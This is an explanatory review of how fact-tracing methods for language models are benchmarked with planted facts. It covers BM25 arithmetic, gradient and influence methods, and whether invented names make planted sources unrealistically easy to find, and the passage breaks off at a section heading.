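# Do invented names and template phrasing make planted facts too easy to trace in language-model training data?

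## How fact tracing is tested with planted facts

Fact tracing is the task of finding the training documents from which a language model learned a given fact. A language model is trained to predict text in a large collection of documents, its training corpus, and picks up facts in the process. For example, a trained model will complete "Marie Curie was born in" with "Warsaw". A tracing method takes such a prompt together with its answer (the pair is the query) and ranks the training documents by how likely each one is to be the source. Documents that state the fact are called its supporting documents, or proponents in some papers. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, proposed the task and built the first quantitative benchmark for it. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, suggest uses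 such as copyright audits, work on misinformation and debugging unsafe behaviour.

### Why a real corpus has no answer key

To grade a tracing method, researchers need to know the right answer in advance, and for an ordinary corpus nobody does, most obviously because the corpus is so large. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model on C4, a collection of web text with 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 365 million passages. That was too many to label by hand, so they used a second language model to judge whether a passage supports a fact. A blind manual check put that judge's false positive rate at 13% and its false negative rate at 11%. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that searches trillions of training tokens, but only for word-for-word matches with a model's output, which don't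 establish which document the model learned the fact from.

Repetition makes matters worse. Dozens of differently worded articles may give Curie's birthplace, and each may have contributed a little.

A model can also infer a fact that no document states. Akyürek and colleagues point out that a model could learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that says he was born in Honolulu, and a list of sentences naming Hawaii would miss that sentence. *TRAK* (2023), the paper behind a tracing method of the same name, gives an example in which it takes two documents to work out which country has the largest pyramid. One places the pyramid in Giza, and the other places Giza in Egypt.

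### The planting procedure

Researchers get around these obstacles by planting made-up facts in the training data, so that they know each fact's source. Akyürek and colleagues called their method "novel fact injection", and later benchmarks use variations of it. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version in detail, with two kinds of planted fact. One is a function that returns the same value whatever its input. The other is a sorting rule, such as one that sends suitcases with a red strap to a queue called Birch and all others to a queue called Cedar.

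The procedure begins with a fact that the model does not already know, so that the model can learn it only from the planted documents. Yu and colleagues added new symbols to the model's vocabulary to name their functions and values, so no earlier text can contain them. Akyürek and colleagues invented numbered entities, such as "entity-4", and linked them at random. Li and colleagues had three language models write encyclopedia-style articles about people, places and concepts that do not exist, then used a model to discard titles that seemed to refer to something real. They kept 3,537 articles.

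Researchers next produce the documents that state each fact. For the functions, Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write texts of 109 to 170 words in seven genres, including a tutorial and a cheat sheet, and they varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50. Every query begins with "The output of", a phrase that their script did not allow in these documents, and uses an input that none of the documents demonstrates. A model trained on the documents therefore has to apply the fact rather than recite a matching string. Researchers may also add distractors, which are documents that resemble the query or the source but do not state the fact. Here, each distractor is a single line about a different function, in the exact wording of the query.

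The researchers then train the model on the documents, usually by taking a finished model and training it a little further. Li and colleagues gave nine models three passes over their articles. Yu and colleagues trained a model with four billion parameters for about 1,000 steps in most settings, which meant 200 passes over each document when there was one document per fact. Ordinary training repeats documents far less than that; the model that Chang and colleagues trained went through C4 twice. The model therefore learns planted facts late in training and from concentrated exposure. The heavy repetition also damaged the model that Yu and colleagues used, whose accuracy on a broad test of academic knowledge fell from 49.5% to between 19.7% and 33.9%, depending on the task.

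Before tracing a fact, researchers check that the model answers questions about it correctly, because an answer can't be traced to a document the model didn't learn from. In Akyürek and colleagues' experiment, training raised accuracy on made-up facts from 0 to 81%. Yu and colleagues found that five documents per function were enough for 100% accuracy when the corpus held no distractors. With one document per sorting rule, however, their models chose the right queue 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They left that setting out of the tests because any tracing score would have measured noise.

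The tracing method then receives the query and ranks the candidate documents. Yu and colleagues ran 200 queries in their main tests, against pools of 50 to 5,000 documents. Akyürek and colleagues reduced the computation by ranking each query's supporting documents against only about 300 others: the 100 best matches from a keyword search, 100 examples with the same answer and 100 random ones.

### The families of method

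Keyword search is the simplest way to rank the documents. The standard formula, BM25, scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. Text embeddings match more loosely, by meaning. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and the method ranks documents by how close their lists are to the query's. Neither method uses the trained model whose knowledge is in question, so both would return the same ranking even if that model had never seen any of the documents.

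The remaining families use the trained model. A method based on internal representations runs the query and each document through the model and compares the numbers its layers produce. This resembles comparing text embeddings, except that the numbers come from the model under study.

Gradient similarity scores a document by comparing its gradient with the query's. A text's gradient is the direction in which the model's parameters, the values that training adjusts, would have to change to make that text more probable. If the two gradients are similar, training on the document should have made the answer more likely, so the document gets a high score.

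Influence functions estimate a more definite quantity: how the model's output would change if someone removed one training document and trained the model again. Measuring this directly would take one retraining per document, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues explain in *Under the Influence* (2026). The estimate starts from the same comparison of gradients and adds a curvature correction, which accounts for how sharply the training error responds to movement in each direction. In practice, the correction gives less weight to directions that are strong in the gradients of very many documents and so carry little information about any one of them. For large models, researchers can only approximate this correction. Sindlinger and colleagues compared a version with no correction, a fairly coarse approximation called TrackStar and a closer one called K-FAC. On factual queries, TrackStar did best,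 K-FAC was close behind and the uncorrected version did worst.

Tracing methods that use the model take much more computation. With 500 candidate documents, Yu and colleagues needed about five seconds on an ordinary processor for BM25, and nearly three hours on a data-centre graphics chip for one influence function and two simpler gradient scores. Results also vary with the model. The benchmark paper *DATE-LM* (2025) tested methods on real-world facts, with ten supporting examples per query. For Pythia-1b, gradient similarity placed 23% of the supporting examples in the top 50, compared with 12% for internal representations. For Llama 3.2 1B, internal representations did better, with 45% compared with 13% for gradient similarity.

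### Scoring a ranked list

Suppose that four documents in a corpus state a planted fact about a function, and that a method returns this list:

| Rank | Document | States the fact? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tutorial on the function | Yes |
| 2 | Distractor about another function | No |
| 3 | Tutorial on another function | No |
| 4 | Cheat sheet on the function | Yes |
| 5 | Distractor about another function | No |

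Recall@k is the share of all supporting documents that appear in the top k results. Here recall@5 is 2 out of 4, or 0.5. Precision@k is the share of the top k results that are supporting documents, so precision@5 is 2 out of 5, or 0.4. The reciprocal rank is one divided by the position of the first supporting document, which is 1 for this list. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average reciprocal rank over all queries. If the first supporting document for a second query were at rank 4, that query's reciprocal rank would be 0.25 and the MRR of the two queries would be 0.625.

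MRR depends only on the rank of the first hit. If 40 documents had stated the fact instead of 4, the same list would still have a reciprocal rank of 1, but its recall@5 would drop to 0.05, with 38 supporting documents missing. Akyürek and colleagues report a similar gap on their made-up facts, where a gradient-based method reached a perfect MRR but a recall@10 of only 8%. Recall was low because ten places could hold only a small part of the supporting set. The method's precision@10 was 99.5%, so nearly every document in the top ten was correct. Yu and colleagues avoid this ceiling by setting k equal to the number of supporting documents for each fact. A perfect ranking then scores 1, and a random one scores 0.01 or 0.02 in their main tests.

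"Recall@k" can also mean a more lenient measure. Chang and colleagues and Li and colleagues count a query as solved if at least one valid source appears in the top k, so the list above scores 1. This may be enough for a reader who wants to see one source, but not for someone who has to delete a fact from the corpus or pay everyone who supplied it. *FASTTRACK* (2024), which presents another tracing method, sets the stricter standard of finding all the supporting material with both high precision and high recall.

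A score also depends on how many documents the method searches. Chang and colleagues ran the TRAK method on real-world facts with about 300 competing sentences per query and got an MRR of 0.401. When they ran it over 19.6 million sentences, the MRR was 0.001.

### Stating a fact and causing an answer

All of these measures treat the supporting documents as the right answer, but a document can be the right answer in two senses. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish corroborative sources, which support what the model said, from contributive sources, which are training data that strongly influenced the model to say it. Reading a document is enough to tell whether it is corroborative. The direct test of whether documents are contributive is to remove them, retrain the model and see whether its answer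 changes.

For natural facts, meaning real-world facts that the model learned from text nobody wrote for the test, the documents that state a fact can differ from the documents that most affect whether the model answers correctly. *TRAK* tested this with 50 queries that a model answered correctly after training. Removing the documents that state the facts and retraining cut accuracy by 12%. Removing the documents that BM25 ranked highest cut it by 10%, and removing those that the TRAK method ranked highest cut it by 34%. Yet the TRAK method was much worse than BM25 at finding documents that state the facts, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.42 against 0.77.

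Yu and colleagues ran a similar experiment and found the same pattern. Removing all 11,522 examples that state any of 50 facts lowered accuracy on those facts by 9 percentage points. An influence function with their modified scoring picked out an equally large set that contained only 28% of those examples, and removing that set lowered accuracy by 46 points. Accuracy on other facts of the same type also fell, by about 14 points, so the influence function had evidently found many documents that help the model answer a type of question, along with some that help it learn the particular fact.

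One possible explanation is that the models in these two experiments had already been trained on much of the material. Sindlinger and colleagues avoided this problem by training models from scratch, and the effect was still small. When they removed the sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, accuracy fell from 18.8% to 15.1% on one corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% on another. Models seem to get many answers from indirect evidence. Chang and colleagues found influential passages that only made a common answer more likely or linked a type of name to a country.

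The two senses are much closer for planted facts. Only the planted documents connect an invented function to its value, so a model that never saw those documents could only guess. This holds for the documents as a group. If fifty documents state the fact, removing one probably won't change the answer. A document that states the fact is guaranteed to be the one whose removal would change the answer only when no other document states it.

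Planting is attractive as a test because the researchers know the source of the fact and know that the model had no other. But the documents that support a planted fact also share an invented name or symbol that occurs only in the planted documents, and the query usually contains it too. Li and colleagues warn that a method that only matches words can look effective when the source, the question and the response share rare names. A method that finds a planted source may therefore have used only the name, not the fact.

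## The case that invented names give the source away

An invented name can be a shortcut, a surface cue that leads a method to the planted documents without any information about what the model learned. Critics object that a method relying on this cue could score well on planted facts but much worse on natural facts with common names.

Li and colleagues make the argument most directly, and apply it to general-purpose text embeddings as well as word matching. Embeddings are meant to compare meanings, but a shared rare name can also make two texts look alike. Li and colleagues expect both kinds of method to fail where tracing matters most, for example when the source words the fact differently, the question is indirect, or irrelevant text surrounds it. An auditor who relied on such a method could blame the wrong document, because the document that most resembles a response may not be the one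 that supplied the fact.

This part of their case rests more on reasoning than on measurement. They did not run BM25 or compare invented names with ordinary ones. Their word-matching baseline, MinHash, estimates the overall overlap between two texts and gives rare words no extra weight, so its near-zero scores are little evidence about names. Their closest measurement compares queries containing only the answer with queries that also contain the question. Adding the question raised one embedding model's recall@10 on plainly worded questions for all nine language models, by 11 to 64 percentage points. The question would normally contain the subject's name as well as what is being asked about it, so the name may account for only part of the rise.

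Yu and colleagues report that BM25 did very well on their own benchmark, which they attribute to the unique symbols that name the functions and the distinctive words in each sorting rule. They list the need for datasets "where surface-level text overlap is not a reliable shortcut" among the limitations of their work.

*DATE-LM* removes the overlap for another reason, to compare methods fairly. It argues that in earlier benchmarks the documents labelled as correct often share wording with the queries, so BM25 and comparisons of internal representations can score highly by exploiting the resemblance. Such a test can't show whether an attribution method that requires more computation detects anything further. *DATE-LM* therefore replaces some entities in its training data, for example Microsoft with Google, to break the match.

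A related doubt comes from work on instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) reports that BM25 mainly captures surface wording, and that its choices differ from those of other methods when examples share a structure but not a vocabulary. The paper suggests that word overlap alone may be a weak basis for attribution in instruction tuning. But instruction tuning teaches behaviour more than individual facts, so the finding applies to word matching in general and only indirectly to names.

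### How BM25 weighs a rare name

The formula for BM25 makes it possible to calculate how much a rare name is worth. Akyürek and colleagues print the version they used. For each word in the query, it computes the following quantity, and the document's score is the sum over all the words:

ln((N + 1) / n) × [ (k + 1) × f / (k × (1 − b + b × L / A) + f) + 1 ]

Here N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. The word occurs f times in the document being scored, which has length L, and A is the average document length. The constants k and b control the effects of repetition and length. Yu and colleagues set k to 1.5 and b to 0.75, and the calculations below use these values.

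The logarithm at the front is the rarity weight. It is close to zero for a word that occurs in every document, and it grows by about 2.3 each time the number of documents containing the word falls by a factor of ten.

The fraction inside the square brackets accounts for repetition and length. For a word that occurs once in a document of average length, it equals exactly 1, so the match adds the word's rarity weight to the score. A second occurrence raises the fraction to 1.43 and a third to 1.67, but it never exceeds 2.5. The fraction falls as documents get longer. A single occurrence counts for 0.2 in a document ten times the average length and up to 1.8 in a very short one. The formula corrects for length because a long document has more chances to contain any given word.

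The "+ 1" at the end doesn't affect the ranking, so the example below leaves it out. As printed, it adds the rarity weight of every query word to every document's score, whether or not the document contains the word, so all scores rise by the same amount.

### A worked example

Suppose that a collection holds one million documents, that five of them mention an invented company called Zorvane, and that the query is "Zorvane was founded in Paris". The rarity weight of "Zorvane" is ln(1,000,000/5), or about 12.2. If "founded" and "Paris" each occur in 20,000 documents, they each have a weight of about 3.9. If "was" occurs in 500,000 documents and "in" occurs in 800,000, their weights are about 0.7 and 0.2.

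The planted source, "Paris is the birthplace of the Zorvane company," states the fact in different words from the query. Its competitor, "Citroën was founded in Paris," shares only the template and the answer with the query. For comparison, a second query uses a natural fact, "Bull was founded in Paris." Bull is a French computer maker whose name is also an ordinary English word. If "bull" occurs in 10,000 documents, its weight is 4.6. The source for this fact has the same wording as the planted one, with "Bull" in place of "Zorvane." Every document has average length and contains each matching word once.

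| Query | Document | Matching words and their weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zorvane was founded in Paris | Planted source | Zorvane 12.2, Paris 3.9 | 16.1 |
| Zorvane was founded in Paris | Citroën document | was 0.7, founded 3.9, in 0.2, Paris 3.9 | 8.7 |
| Bull was founded in Paris | Natural source | Bull 4.6, Paris 3.9 | 8.5 |
| Bull was founded in Paris | Citroën document | was 0.7, founded 3.9, in 0.2, Paris 3.9 | 8.7 |

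In the first ranking, the planted source places above the Citroën document only because of the invented name. Without the name, it would score 3.9. With it, the source's lead is so large that length hardly matters, because the Citroën document could score no more than 15.9 even if it were extremely short.

The natural source states its fact just as clearly but scores 0.2 too low to rank first. A second mention of "Bull" would be enough to put it first, with a score of 10.5. The natural source also competes with more documents. If "bull" and "Paris" were spread independently through the collection, about 200 documents would contain both words by chance, and BM25 would have little basis for ranking the source above any of them. By contrast, no document outside the planted five contains "Zorvane".

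Yu and colleagues wrote distractors that, like the Citroën document, share the query's wording and answer but not its name. BM25 still reached an average recall of 0.96 with these distractors in the collection.

### What the shortcut depends on

The name gives the source away in this example because the query repeats it exactly, few other documents contain it, and the documents that do contain it state the fact. The shortcut weakens if any of these conditions fails, but a planted benchmark can guarantee all three. For instance, Yu and colleagues' script rejected any document that left out the function's symbol, and it restored the symbol's brackets where the writing model had dropped them.

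**The query repeats the name exactly.** If the planted documents called the company "ZV Group" and never "Zorvane", the source's score would drop from 16.1 to 3.9, and the Citroën document would overtake it. Akyürek and colleagues included a mild form of this problem in their made-up facts by writing each entity in four ways, such as "entity-4", "4-entity", "entity-IV" and "IV-entity". Their version of BM25 separates words only at spaces, so it treats these as four unrelated words. If the four forms are equally common, about a quarter of the documents that support a fact will use the same form of the subject's name as the query. Aliases do much more damage when a fact has only one source. Each of these facts had dozens of supporting examples, so a quarter of them could still fill most or all of the top ten places.

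*IdioLink* (2026) offers an analogy from research on idioms. It tests how well search methods find documents that express an idiom's meaning, some of which contain the idiom and some of which don't. BM25 scored 59 out of 100 on a measure of the first ten results. It scored 36 on a measure that covers as many results as there are relevant documents, because it often missed those without the idiom. An alias could have the same effect in fact tracing, with BM25 finding only the documents that use the name in the query.

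**Few other documents contain the name.** The rarity weight falls slowly as a name becomes more common. If 500 documents mentioned Zorvane instead of five, its weight would still be 7.6. The planted source would rank above the Citroën document until about 8,000 documents contained the name. Well before then, however, other documents about Zorvane could outrank the source, because the name can't distinguish it from them.

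A name also doesn't have to be very rare, as long as only the right documents contain it. In the main tests that Yu and colleagues ran without distractors, each function had an equal share of the documents, so its symbol appeared in one in 50 documents. The formula above gives such a symbol a weight of 3.9, the same as "Paris" in the example. BM25 still found every supporting document for every function, because no other document contained the symbol.

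**The documents that contain the name state the fact.** Suppose instead that only one of the five Zorvane documents says where the company was founded, and another reads "Zorvane was sued in Paris". The second document matches four words of the query and scores 17.0, so it ranks above the true source. BM25 can still use the name to find the five Zorvane documents, but not to identify which one states the fact. If the five were ranked in random order, the average reciprocal rank would be about 0.46, compared with 1 when all five state the fact.

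Recall@10 would not detect this failure, because all five documents fit into the top ten. A test that uses documents of this kind has to score the very top of the ranking, or include more of them than the list has places. Li and colleagues' benchmark includes such documents, which are edited articles that keep the entity's name but lack the facts needed to answer the questions.

### Rare names in natural facts

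Defenders of planted facts can reply that names also identify the sources of natural facts. A document about a company normally contains the company's name, and so does a question about it. Many natural facts concern people and places that few documents mention. A real composer's name that occurs in five documents out of a million would have the same rarity weight as "Zorvane".

The natural facts that Akyürek and colleagues used suggest that such cases are common. Their collection of sentences from encyclopedia abstracts contains 552,381 different facts about 310,197 subjects, or fewer than two per subject on average. One of their sample queries is about the employer of the journalist Mishal Husain, which is the BBC. The top two BM25 results were versions of the same sentence, which names Husain and is about a BBC spelling programme. The third result, about an unnamed man who "now works for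 the BBC", resembles the query more closely but does not support the fact. The results are in the same order as in the Zorvane example, but here the name is real.

The Husain example also shows how an answer key can favour methods that match names. The sentence about the spelling programme reports that Husain took over as word pronouncer, which implies work for the BBC but doesn't quite state it. It counts as a supporting document because the dataset's annotations link it to the fact and mark where the subject and the answer appear. A method that looks for both names will therefore do well on this benchmark, even though neither name is invented. *DATE-LM* directs its complaint about word overlap at natural-fact benchmarks of this kind.

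Even a name made of common words can be distinctive. If a person's first name and surname each occur in 10,000 documents, their weights add up to 9.2. A source that contained the full name and "Paris" would score 13.1, well above the 8.7 of the Citroën document. The Bull example is close to a worst case for natural facts because the name is a single ordinary word. A full name is still a weaker cue than an invented one, because BM25 scores each word separately and the two words add just as much to a document's score when they belong to two different people.

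The dispute is therefore about degree, since natural facts often meet one or two of the conditions for the shortcut, while a planted benchmark can meet all three for every query. How far a score on planted facts overstates performance on natural ones depends partly on which natural facts someone wants to trace. The gap should be small for an obscure composer with a single short biography, whose name leads almost directly to the source, and much larger for Marie Curie, whom a great many documents mention without giving her birthplace.

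## The case that invented facts make the fairer test

Researchers who plant facts can argue that natural facts are a less fair test than invented ones. Akyürek and colleagues, who built a benchmark of each kind, give three reasons. A model may already know a natural fact before it trains on the test documents, or it may infer the fact from other facts. The query and the source also usually share words, which favours BM25. Invented facts can remove all three problems because the researchers know what the model has seen and choose the wording of the documents.

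### Prior knowledge, inference and shared wording

A gradient-based method can detect a source only if training on that source changed the model. If the model had already learned the fact, training on more documents about it changes the model very little, so the method has almost nothing to detect. Akyürek and colleagues call this saturation. It was a reasonable concern for their model, mT5-base, because its original training data included all of Wikipedia, the source of their natural facts. Before any further training, the model had the right answer among its top three guesses for 24.3% of the natural-fact queries.

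Yu and colleagues derive how quickly the signal fades. Suppose that the model gives the correct word a probability p. Ordinary training reduces the loss −ln(p), and the gradient of that loss can be rewritten as follows:

gradient of −ln(p) = (1 − p) × gradient of −ln(p / (1 − p))

The gradient on the right, measured at the model's output scores, has a length between about 1 and 1.41 for any p, so the factor 1 − p controls the strength of the signal. Half of the signal is left when p is 0.5, and only a hundredth is left when p is 0.99.

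To limit saturation, Akyürek and colleagues tested natural facts only with queries that the model learned during the further training. A query counted as learned if the right answer was outside the model's top three guesses before that training and ranked first after it. They acknowledge that this filter is imperfect, because a model that fails a query may still have been close to the answer and needed only a little more training. Its original training may also have included many similar sentences, in which case each one deserves only a little of the credit.

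Chang and colleagues found a pattern that fits this account in a much larger model. For facts of moderate frequency, close to 40% of the top ten passages ranked by their gradient-based method stated the fact. The share dropped for the most frequent facts, those whose two entities appear together in at least 10,000 passages. They suggest that the model learned these facts early, leaving little gradient by the end of training. But they also blame faulty queries, such as one that treats the word "City" as the name of a particular place.

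Inference causes a different kind of error, because the answer key can be wrong about where the model learned something. In *TRAK*'s example, a model may learn to call a person from Korea "Korean" from a sentence saying that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian. A method that returned the Bulgarian sentence would be right about the cause, but the benchmark would mark it wrong.

Shared wording helps BM25 in particular, as in the Husain example. Researchers can vary the names and phrasing of invented facts as much as they like, but they have little control over the wording of natural facts, because other people wrote the sentences.

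### FTRACE-TREx and FTRACE-Synth

The natural-fact benchmark, FTRACE-TREx, combines two existing datasets. TREx contains sentences from the opening summaries of Wikipedia articles, annotated with the facts they express. Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Mishal Husain, "works for" and the BBC. LAMA contains facts of the same kind, each written as a short sentence from a template. Akyürek and colleagues used the LAMA sentences as queries and the TREx sentences as training data, and counted a TREx sentence as supporting a query if its annotations included the same fact.

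Akyürek and colleagues turned every sentence into fill-in-the-blank exercises by hiding either the subject or the object of one of its facts. This produced 1,560,453 training examples and 31,479 queries, which cover 41 relations. A query has 83 supporting examples on average, but that figure counts a sentence again each time a different part of it is hidden. For scoring, they merged these versions and gave each sentence the best score among them.

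FTRACE-Synth imitates this structure with invented facts. It has 5,000 numbered entities, each written in four forms, with Arabic or Roman numerals before or after the word "entity". It borrows 37 relations from TREx and gives each one two phrasings. For instance, "was born in" alternates with "'s birth place is", and "was awarded the" with "given to", which also reverses the order of the names. Akyürek and colleagues linked the entities at random to make 50,000 facts. The relation phrases are ordinary English, but knowing what a birthplace is doesn't help a model guess which entity is the birthplace of another.

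Every training example joins two facts, because real sentences often state more than one. One example reads "(blank) given to 3692-entity, entity-2686 was awarded the (blank)", and the missing names are entity-1138 and entity-MMMMDCLIII. The second half of the example answers the query "(blank) given to entity-2686", though it words the relation differently. Akyürek and colleagues generated 3,190,000 examples by hiding different names and pairing different facts. They wrote two queries for each of 5,000 of the facts, with the names in different forms.

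According to the paper, each query has 62 supporting examples on average, but its scores imply about twice as many. As mentioned earlier, TracIn, the gradient-based method in the study, had a precision@10 of 99.5% and a recall@10 of 8%. About ten supporting examples were therefore 8% of the total, which gives about 124 per query. The higher number also fits the dataset's size, since 3.19 million examples with two facts each come to about 128 examples per fact.

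### A short list of candidates

TracIn adds up gradient similarity over several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Akyürek and colleagues used either three checkpoints from the model's original training or three from its further training.

The short list described earlier contains the supporting examples and up to 300 others. Scoring one query against it took about 15 minutes on graphics processors. At that rate, scoring the query against all of FTRACE-TREx would take roughly six weeks. Among the others, Akyürek and colleagues included 100 examples with the same answer as the query, because methods that use the model tend to pick these whether or not they state the fact.

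BM25's top 100 results are all on the short list, so its MRR is the same as it would be in a search of the whole dataset. TracIn's MRR is an upper bound, because a full search could only add competitors. A lead for TracIn on the short list might therefore disappear in a full search, but a lead for BM25 would not.

This matters most for FTRACE-Synth, where each example names four entities. Any given entity therefore appears in about 2,500 examples, nearly all of which state other facts about it. Many of BM25's top 100 results use the same written form of a name as the query. A method that recognises an entity in all four forms would have more trouble with examples that use the other forms, but the top 100 omits most of those.

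### The original results

The paper reports MRR as a percentage, so 100 is a perfect score. Each figure below is an average over two or three random samples of 200 queries.

| Method | MRR, natural facts | Recall@10, natural facts | MRR, invented facts | Precision@10, invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the answer only | 14.50 | 10.32 | 36.47 | 30.43 |
| BM25 | 77.55 | 60.89 | 87.69 | 52.02 |
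| TracIn, checkpoints from further training | 48.56 | 56.02 | 100.00 | 99.50 |
| TracIn, checkpoints from original training | 62.38 | 57.54 | not reported | not reported |
| Internal representations after further training | 64.29 | 57.89 | 99.58 | 97.12 |

On natural facts, BM25 did best even though Akyürek and colleagues left its settings at their defaults and tuned the other methods extensively. Its lead over the better version of TracIn was about three percentage points in recall@10, and its lead in MRR was much larger. On invented facts, TracIn put a supporting example first for every query. Akyürek and colleagues conclude that methods that use the model may have advantages over keyword search once a test controls for saturation and shared wording.

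These results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from a single model with 580 million parameters, and later researchers have rerun the natural-fact set with other models and methods. When *TRAK* reran it with a smaller version of mT5, TracIn reached an MRR of only 9 on the same scale. *FASTTRACK* and Yu and colleagues also used the set. BM25 was still well ahead when *DATE-LM* tested models with up to eight billion parameters.

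### Why BM25 scores high when names vary

The four written forms were supposed to make word matching harder, yet BM25's MRR was higher on invented facts than on natural ones. A rough calculation illustrates how this could happen. It assumes that the form of each name is chosen independently in every example, with each form equally likely.

A supporting example then has a 1 in 4 chance of using the query's form of the subject and a 1 in 4 chance of using its form of the answer, so it has a 1 in 16 chance of matching both names exactly. If a query has 62 supporting examples, about four of them match both names on average, and the probability that at least one does is 1 − (15/16)^62, or about 98%.

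Such an example is very likely to rank first. Each form of a name occurs in about one example in 5,000, which gives it a rarity weight of 8.5. A distinctive word from one phrasing of a relation, such as "awarded", occurs in about one in 37 and has a weight of 3.6. If we ignore length and common words, an example that matches both names scores 17.0 from the names alone, while one that matches a single name and the relation scores 12.1.

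MRR stays high because it depends only on the rank of the first supporting example. Precision@10 is the share of the top ten examples that support the fact, and it is lower because BM25 runs out of exact matches after about four. It fills the remaining places with examples that match only one of the names, and these often state a different fact about the same entity. The measured precision of 52% means about five of the top ten were correct.

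The calculation is only a rough model of the benchmark. With 124 supporting examples instead of 62, about eight would match both names on average, and BM25's precision should have been higher than it was. Punctuation may be one reason it wasn't. Some of the printed examples have a comma but no space between two names, and a program that separates words only at spaces would treat the two names as a single unfamiliar word.

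That way of separating words also explains much of BM25's difficulty with the four forms. If the program had also split words at hyphens, "entity-4" and "4-entity" would both have contained the word "4", and each name would effectively have had two forms instead of four. One in four supporting examples, or 15 to 16 of the 62, would then have matched both names, which is enough to fill the top ten. Language models break unfamiliar strings into smaller pieces, so the two forms probably share a piece for the number. TracIn and the internal representations may therefore have benefited from a surface match that BM25 missed. Consistent with this, both did best on natural facts when they used only the embedding layer, which stores an entry for each piece of text.

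### What the comparison can't separate

TracIn's MRR was 51 points higher on invented facts than on natural ones when it used checkpoints from further training, while BM25's was 10 points higher. This doesn't establish that natural facts understate how well gradient-based attribution works, because the two datasets differ in many ways. The invented facts were new to the model, but they also came in short, uniform sentences, had more supporting examples per query and involved numbered names.

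The baseline that only checks the answer is a useful control. It uses no gradients and no names other than the answer, yet its MRR still rose from 14.50 to 36.47. The number of supporting examples could explain much of this rise. A random order gives an MRR of about 37 when 62 of 362 candidates support a fact, but less than 12 when only 10 of 310 do. Having more supporting examples may account for part of every method's gain.

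BM25 doesn't use the model, so less saturation can't explain its improvement, which must come from the text, the names or the number of supporting examples. Fading gradients also can't explain why the method based on internal representations improved from 64.29 to 99.58, because it doesn't use gradients. TracIn improved more than either, so saturation may account for some of its gain, but the experiment can't show how much.

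Another result in the paper counts against saturation as the main explanation. Akyürek and colleagues also tested facts that the model had learned during its original training. For these facts, TracIn did better with checkpoints from the further training (an MRR of 64.18) than with checkpoints from the original training (54.45). If saturation were the main explanation, gradients from the further training should have been nearly useless, because the model already knew the facts. For facts learned during the further training, checkpoints from the original training did better. Akyürek and colleagues warn against comparing the two groups of facts, because facts learned earlier have about 2.5 times as many supporting examples, but that warning doesn't apply to comparing checkpoints on the same group.

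The version of TracIn they used also compensates for some of the fading, because it scales gradients to the same length before comparing them. This cancels the factor 1 − p when the answer is a single piece of text. In a longer answer, the pieces the model already predicts well still count for less than the others. Akyürek and colleagues conclude that saturation is an important factor, which is compatible with their data but not established by them.

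A cleaner experiment would keep the documents the same and change only the names. *SynthWorlds* (2025) describes a way to do this, though for a different purpose, separating reasoning from stored knowledge. It takes connected facts from a knowledge base, gives the entities made-up names and has language models write documents about them. It then puts the real names back to produce a second, matching set. If researchers ran BM25 on both sets, any difference in its scores would come from the names. The comparison would be harder to interpret for a gradient-based method, because its scores could also reflect what the model already knew about the real entities.

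### BM25's success as evidence against gradient methods

Yu and colleagues write that BM25's success "reveals a critical gap" in gradient-based methods, which fail to extract the link between the query and its source even though it is plainly there in the text. Critics of planted facts instead see BM25's high scores as a sign that the test is too easy. But because the model had no source for the answer other than the planted documents, a method for finding the cause of that answer should rank them first, whether or not a keyword search could do the same.

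This argument holds even if a rare name makes the source easy to find. A high score would then show little about whether a method can trace facts without such a name. A low score would still be evidence that the method is weak, because it missed the source despite an obvious clue.

The argument is much weaker for natural facts because of the gap described earlier between stating a fact and causing an answer. Chang and colleagues measured this gap by training a finished model for one more step on a retrieved sentence and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer. On average, sentences chosen by BM25 raised it by 0.41 percentage points and sentences labelled as stating the fact by 0.52. Sentences chosen by their gradient-based method raised it by 0.90, although fewer of these stated the fact. In Yu and colleagues' retraining experiment on FTRACE-TREx, BM25's selection contained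 76% of the supporting examples, but removing it lowered accuracy by only 15 percentage points, about half as much as removing the examples chosen by a standard influence function. *TRAK* accordingly attributes its method's low score to the benchmark rather than the method.

Planted facts rule out that defence, so the gradient methods' failures there need another explanation. Yu and colleagues trace them partly to the same factor, 1 − p, this time in the training documents. By the end of training, a model may have read a planted document dozens of times and confidently predict the words that state the fact. The gradient at those words then shrinks, and less predictable words elsewhere in the document dominate the score. Invented facts therefore remove the saturation that comes from prior knowledge, but heavy repetition can cause saturation again.

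A mismatch in format could also be part of the explanation, but not all of it. *FASTTRACK* notes that gradient similarity is meaningful only when the query and the training data have the same question-and-answer construction, and Yu and colleagues deliberately phrased their queries unlike any supporting document. Yet when they kept the same queries and documents but used a loss without the factor 1 − p and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document, recall rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. Much of the evidence was evidently present in the gradients but obscured by the usual way of scoring a document.

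## Does keyword search do better on invented names than on natural facts?

In the results so far, BM25 scores lower on natural facts than on planted ones, although no experiment isolates the effect of the names. It still beats gradient-based methods at finding sources for natural facts, often by a wide margin, when researchers rank documents in the ordinary way. If invented names give BM25 an unfair advantage, its scores should be lower on natural facts, and its lead over gradient-based methods should shrink or disappear. People who defend planted facts expect a smaller difference, because real names also lead to the documents that mention them.

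### Finding passages that state a natural fact

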